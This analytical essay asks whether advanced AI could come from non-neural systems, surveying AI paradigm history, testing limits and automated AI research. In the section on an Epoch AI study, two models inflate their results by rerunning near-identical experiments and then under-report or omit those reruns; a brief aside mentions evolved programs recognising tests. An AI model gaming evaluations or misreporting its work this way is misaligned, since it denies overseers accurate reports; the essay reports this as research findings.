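Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of checking a system from no quantitative guarantee at level 0 to a proof that people can read at level 10. Several of the lower levels treat the system as a black box. Testers can give it a standard set of tasks, generate random variations on them, or use an automatic tool that uses each answer to search for a harder question. None of these tests requires weights or activations, so they would work on a symbolic system.

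Other methods use information about the system's internals. One is to record which internal states a test has reached and then try to reach the rest. This is often easier with ordinary code than with a neural network, because engineers can see which lines have run.

Black-box tests would still need adapting. Many tests for dangerous biological knowledge consist of questions in ordinary language. A chemistry planner that took only formulas as input could not answer them, but it might be able to design a poison. The tester would have to give it a safe design problem of similar difficulty and judge the result.

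The amount of testing also limits what anyone can conclude. A system that fails once in a million tasks on average still has a 37% chance of completing a million tasks without a failure. To be 95% confident that failures were rarer than that, a tester would need about three million successful tasks in a row, under conditions like those of real use. Even this would be weak evidence if the system could recognise a test, as Charles Ofria's evolved programs did.

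Test results apply only to the version tested. A program synthesiser that kept adding operations to its library could gain new abilities after release without another training run. Regulators would have to decide how much the library could change before the developer had to test the system again.

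## How likely is a non-neural route?

The more likely a non-neural system is, the more work regulators and alignment researchers should put into preparing for one. AI researchers have changed their preferred method several times since the 1950s, so the field's history gives some idea of how long a paradigm lasts and what remains of it afterwards.

### Seventy years of changing methods

Neural networks are older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Between 1957 and 1961 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, which learned to recognise images by adjusting its weights. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes a hardware version with 400 light sensors and electric motors that turned the dials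 storing the weights.

Symbolic AI displaced the perceptron during the 1960s. In 1969 two of its leaders, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, showed that a perceptron with a single layer cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and suppose the neuron switches on when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

A single neuron cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The neuron must stay off when both inputs are 0, so its threshold θ cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than θ. Because θ is not negative, the sum of the weights is also greater than θ, and the neuron wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. A second layer solves the problem, but Rosenblatt died in 1971, funders withdrew, and most AI researchers gave up on neural networks.

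Symbolic AI had ample funding as well as a theorem in its favor. From 1964 to 1974, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what ARPA, a US military research agency, and the Air Force spent on AI. Their programs reasoned well in simplified worlds, such as a board game or a few rooms containing a handful of objects, but badly anywhere else. By the early 1970s, American and British funders were cutting their support.

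Expert systems revived symbolic AI in the 1980s by replacing the simplified worlds with specialists' knowledge. MYCIN, for example, diagnosed blood infections with 600 rules. But large sets of rules were hard to maintain, as XCON's developers found. Customers also had to buy expensive specialised workstations just as ordinary computers were becoming cheap and powerful, and the market soon collapsed.

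Methods that learn from data then took over. A Bayesian network, popular in the 1990s, is a diagram of named variables, such as "smoker" and "cough", with arrows showing which variables influence which and probabilities that measure how strongly. A support vector machine, popular in the 2000s, finds the boundary between two categories that leaves the widest gap on either side.

By then, neural networks had overcome the limit that Minsky and Papert found. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate the derivatives that gradient descent needs in a network with several layers. But a neural network might settle on a poor solution, whereas users of support vector machines could prove that they had found the best boundary. Reviewers rejected papers on neural networks for that reason. One computer vision researcher told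 Cardon and colleagues that nobody wanted to eat with Yann LeCun when he was a guest professor at the laboratory.

Larger data sets reversed the ranking of support vector machines and neural networks. A support vector machine that can draw complicated boundaries normally compares every pair of examples. The 9,298 handwritten digits that LeCun used in the late 1980s make about 43 million pairs, while the 1.2 million images in the ImageNet recognition contest make about 720 billion. In 2012 a deep network from Hinton's group won that contest by about ten percentage points. At the announcement, LeCun told a colleague that these networks were exactly the same as the ones he had invented in the 1980s.

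| Method | Heyday | What displaced it | What later methods kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | Late 1950s and 1960s | Symbolic AI | Weighted sums and adjustable weights, in deep learning |
| Symbolic reasoning programs | Mid-1960s and 1970s | Expert systems | Chains of inference, in expert systems; tree search, in AlphaGo |
| Expert systems | 1980s | Methods that learn from data | Uncertain links between named facts, in Bayesian networks |
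| Bayesian networks | 1990s | Support vector machines, then deep learning | Little in either, though probabilistic programs continue the idea |
| Support vector machines | 2000s | Deep learning | A final sorting step in some early deep image systems |
| Deep learning | 2010s to now | Nothing so far | |

Deep learning's history shows that a successor could be an existing method that most researchers ignore, though most such methods stay neglected. The table also shows that every leading method since the 1990s has learned from data, and the field has not gone back to writing most of a system's knowledge by hand.

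### Cyc and the cost of writing everything down

Cyc, the store of common-sense statements that Doug Lenat began in 1984, is the longest test of hand-written knowledge. Its 25 million statements average about 600,000 a year since then. If each is about ten words long, they come to 250 million words, while large language models learn from trillions. Cyc has had paying customers, so Cardon and colleagues exaggerate when they describe it as an unfinished masterpiece that everyone in AI admired and nobody used. But it never became a foundation for other people's AI systems, which Lenat had hoped it would.

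Much of the difficulty comes from exceptions. The rule that people love their children needs further rules for those who don't, and those rules have exceptions of their own. In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) gives the same reason for the decline of knowledge-based systems in general. They needed too many rules before they could do anything useful, which raised costs and slowed the work.

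Cyc is therefore strong evidence against writing knowledge by hand, but much weaker evidence against storing it as rules or code, because a program synthesiser could in principle learn millions of rules without anyone typing them. DreamCoder and AlexNot learn their programs, though so far only small ones.

### Five changes or two?

For an article in MIT Technology Review, Hao counted words in the abstracts of 16,625 AI papers posted to an online repository by November 2018. Words such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule" became much rarer in the early 2000s, while "data", "network" and "performance" became more common. Mentions of neural networks rose sharply in the early 2010s. Looking at earlier history as well, Hao concluded that a different technique had essentially dominated each decade. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, expected the 2020s to be no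 different, which would mean an early end to the era of deep learning.

Cardon and colleagues compared citations to 65,522 publications on symbolic methods and 106,278 on neural networks. The symbolic publications had more influence from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, and the neural network publications had more from the mid-1990s. By this measure, the field has changed direction twice in sixty years, from neural networks to symbolic methods and back.

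The two studies also date the return of neural networks more than fifteen years apart. Cardon and colleagues' interviewees remembered 1995 to 2007 as a terrible time for neural networks, although neural networks were ahead in citations. This is probably because the citation database covers every science, so it includes engineers who used small networks as a tool while AI conferences were rejecting papers about them. The repository Hao used has a separate AI section, but it goes back only to 1993 and contains a fraction of the field's work.

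Anyone who expects the dominant AI technique to change every decade should be surprised that deep learning still dominates in late 2026. MIT Technology Review, which published Hao's forecast, seems to have changed its view. According to TechTarget, the magazine's 2026 list of important developments in AI suggests that the successors to today's large language models may be large language models with improved designs.

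### What a paradigm's age implies

There is a way to estimate how long a paradigm will last without deciding how many came before it. Suppose it has lasted a years so far and will last T years in total, and that today is equally likely to fall at any point in its life. The fraction of its life that is already over, a/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The paradigm will end within t more years if T is less than a + t, which means that a/T is greater than a/(a + t). The probability of that is

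1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

The chance reaches 25% when t is a third of a, and 50% when t equals a. A paradigm therefore has an even chance of lasting to at least twice its current age.

Scott Alexander applied this rule, a version of Lindy's Law, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) to answer people who say that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer was nine years old, so he gave a 25% chance that an equally important advance would arrive within three years. He gave the same chance that an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates from 2010, would arrive within five years.

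The starting date makes an enormous difference:

| Counting from | Age in 2026 | Years until a 25% chance of ending | Chance of ending within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 | 53% |
| The ImageNet contest, 2012 | 14 | 4.7 | 42% |
| Backpropagation, 1986 | 40 | 13 | 20% |
| The perceptron, 1957 | 69 | 23 | 13% |

The rows measure different things. Another kind of neural network could replace the transformer, which would not bring a non-neural route any closer. The older dates are a better fit for neural networks as a whole, but counting from them includes decades when few people in AI used neural networks. The start date also affects the estimated chance that a change would come in time to matter. If transformative AI is five years away on the current path, the chance that something displaces the paradigm first is 5/19 (26%) counting from 2012, but only 5/74 (7%)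 counting from 1957.

By design, the rule uses only a method's age, so it gives thriving and failing methods of the same age the same prospects. When Hao's article appeared in 2019, deep learning had dominated for seven years, and the rule would have given it a 50% chance of losing that position by 2026. Deep learning kept the position, but a single outcome with even odds is little evidence of whether the rule works.

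Calendar years may also be the wrong unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 2012. But new ideas may be getting harder to find. Alexander thinks these two effects usually cancel out, but he expects the next paradigm to arrive sooner than the rule predicts because of the exceptional growth of AI research and help from AI itself.

A paradigm's age also doesn't help predict what will come next. AI researchers have turned away from neural networks twice, for symbolic AI in the 1960s and for support vector machines and other statistical methods in the 1990s and 2000s. Only the first shift led to hand-written rules, and two cases are too few to reliably estimate how often that happens.

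### Why neural networks might last

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for the staying power of neural networks in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Computing then gets cheaper, and general methods that can use the extra computing power overtake the hand-built ones. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess engine Stockfish's switch to a neural evaluation a year later fits this pattern.

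Sutton's essay argues against building in human knowledge, though people often treat it as an argument for neural networks. It names search as well as learning among the general methods that keep improving with more computation. The lesson therefore counts against Cyc, and to some extent against AXIOM and BPL, whose designers built in a good deal about objects and pen strokes. It doesn't count against a program synthesiser that could learn its own operations and improve steadily with more computing power. However, the computation needed for search grows exponentially with the length of the program, so a thousand times more computing power may add only two steps if each step has 50 options.

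Results from 2026, including language models' high scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles, strengthen the case that transformative AI will come from neural networks. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions about future events, a task that involves weighing uncertain evidence. Specialised systems from start-ups reached this level first, with general-purpose models about six months behind. Alexander argues that leading companies will not risk money on a new paradigm while such gains continue.

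A dominant method can also last because its wide use gives it an advantage. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* discusses economies of scale, in which wider adoption of a technology makes it more attractive than its competitors. Companies have bought enormous numbers of chips that are good at multiplying tables of numbers, which suits neural networks. A SAT solver works by following logical branches and gains much less from such hardware. A better method might therefore look worse for years because it lacked suitable chips, software or trained workers. This makes a switch to another method less likely, but it also makes the popularity of neural networks only weak evidence that they are the best approach.

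Another reason Alexander gives to expect neural networks in the first AGI is that the human brain is a neural network with general intelligence. There is no comparable known example of a purely symbolic mind. The brain shows that one route exists but doesn't rule out others, just as birds showed that flight was possible but not that aircraft had to flap their wings. It also supports neural networks in general more than the way developers train them today.

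### Why they might not

The Computing Community Consortium, an American group that promotes computing research, asked what could replace the current paradigm. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) point out that people hailed each earlier paradigm as a new age of AI, and that each produced important applications before it was replaced. Researchers find it hard to imagine a dominant paradigm being replaced, because its supporters draw attention to its strengths and most people are busy using them. Its limits and its successor's strengths often become obvious only in retrospect.

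In 2025 critics thought those limits were already visible. Jensen and colleagues cite weaknesses in planning and causal reasoning. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that systems of the time could not learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past events. Some of these criticisms are now out of date. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and use them to plan. The lack of continuous learning is harder to dismiss, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

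Jensen and colleagues describe six possible successors, chosen for being possible, whether or not they are likely:

- Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with logic and explicit knowledge.
- Neuromorphic AI runs on hardware that imitates the brain's neurons.
- Embodied AI learns by acting in the physical world.
- Multi-agent AI divides work among many specialised systems.
- Human-centred AI builds social understanding into systems that work with people.
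- Quantum AI uses quantum computers.

None of these requires developers to give up neural networks, and two of them have networks of some kind at their core. Only neuro-symbolic AI gives explicit knowledge a central role, and it is a hybrid by definition. It is also hard to build, because a network spreads a concept over many numerical activations while a logical rule needs a definite symbol, and Jensen and colleagues write that nobody has found a universal way to translate between them. Jensen and colleagues want the US government to keep funding a broad range of AI research, which gives them an interest in concluding that alternatives deserve attention, though it doesn't make their history wrong.

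Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, reject the idea that scaling is all AI needs and argue that large models still reason unreliably. They consider neuro-symbolic systems the most promising path, especially where people need explanations they can trust. Even Marcus, one of the best-known critics of deep learning, wants to combine networks with symbols. Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church", which makes their prediction easier to fulfil because almost any network that relies on explicit reasoning could count.

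### Could AI find the next paradigm itself?

Rohin Shah argued against working on alternatives on the grounds that a researcher who picks one of a hundred will almost certainly pick wrongly. Automated researchers could change that by trying all hundred. Companies already use AI for much of their research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle "incremental work between major paradigm shifts" and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. The British government's AI Security Institute was more cautious in its November *Technical primer*, which says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

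The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent something new (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a better way to train a language model after pretraining, giving each 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came out too recently for either model to have seen it.

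On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical runs. If a change has no effect and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its repeats out of its write-up entirely.

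Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short, so implementing a known idea was an obstacle too. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without labeling it as such, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several failed experiments.

This was a single task, and it compared the models with a published human success that most researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched either. Even so, the models could not invent a new training method for an existing kind of network, which is a far smaller step than inventing a new paradigm.

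The company Prime Intellect also found little originality when it ran automated research with several 2026 models. The models differed greatly in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) gives a more optimistic account. Its system, The AI Scientist, chose a topic, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The bar was low, however, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

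For now, automated research probably favours neural networks. It makes incremental work easier, and nearly all current incremental work is on neural networks. Models also tend to borrow from the research they were trained on, which is mostly about neural networks too. That would change if models became good enough to test neglected ideas properly. A company could then devote a small share of its computing power to approaches such as symbolic descent, the unpublished method Ndea is pursuing, without asking any researcher to risk their career on them.

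### Two polls that seem to disagree

Researchers' opinions seem at first to favour symbolic methods. AAAI (2025), which runs one of the largest AI conferences, published a survey of 475 respondents, of whom two-thirds were mainly in universities and about a fifth were students. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

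The survey also asked what share of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Among those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, and 24.8% said three-quarters or more. But only slightly over 55% of respondents, roughly 260 people, chose to answer the questions about reasoning. About 160 of them, a third of the whole sample, said at least half. People who study reasoning were probably more likely to answer, since 79% of this group called the topic relevant to their own research. The question is also hard to interpret because there is no agreed way to measure what percentage of a system is symbolic.

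Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus seem to think a non-neural route is unlikely. When Barnett asked *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, 267 of them gave a median probability of 95%. The mean was lower, at 84.8%, because a minority gave much lower figures. These numbers date from 2025 at the latest, so they don't reflect the past year's progress, which would more plausibly have raised them than lowered them. The forecasters are also volunteers, and many may share the same assumptions.

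A hybrid would let both groups be right. AlphaProof depends on a large neural network, so it is clearly based on deep learning, but it also depends on a tree search and a proof checker, and someone could reasonably call those parts symbolic. The 76% who doubted that current approaches need only more computing power and data were not predicting that neural networks would disappear. Support for combining methods was higher than support for symbolic ones, with 76.9% of those who answered the reasoning questions rating the integration of learning and reasoning as very important.

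### Separate odds for separate routes

Neither poll included a question about systems with no neural network at all. The Metaculus forecast implies a 5% chance (by the median) or about 15% (by the mean) that the first AGI will not be based on deep learning. Part of that probability covers brain emulation and neural networks that learn in some other way, as Steven Byrnes's brain-like systems might. The remainder suggests a chance of a few per cent for a purely non-neural system. The technical evidence also suggests that the chance is low. AlexNot and AXIOM work only in small worlds, the strongest solvers and theorem provers cannot set their own problems, and the leading critics of deep learning do not propose abandoning it.

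The likelihood of a hybrid depends on how broadly the term is defined. If it covers any neural network that relies on programs, solvers or proof checkers for essential work, a hybrid is more likely than not, because many of the strongest systems of 2026 already fit that description. A hybrid that keeps most of its knowledge in readable code or explicit models is much less likely. DreamCoder did this for lists, and MDA does it for a chemical reaction, but no one has done it for anything close to general ability. Being able to read, edit and prove things about the explicit part would help people most in this second kind of hybrid.

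All these figures concern the first system to reach AGI. A neural system that capable could later write a non-neural successor, perhaps because code takes less compute to run or is easier to verify. AlphaEvolve has done this on a small scale by writing a scheduling rule that runs without a language model. A non-neural system is therefore more likely to matter eventually than to come first, though by then AI systems might be doing much of the alignment work.
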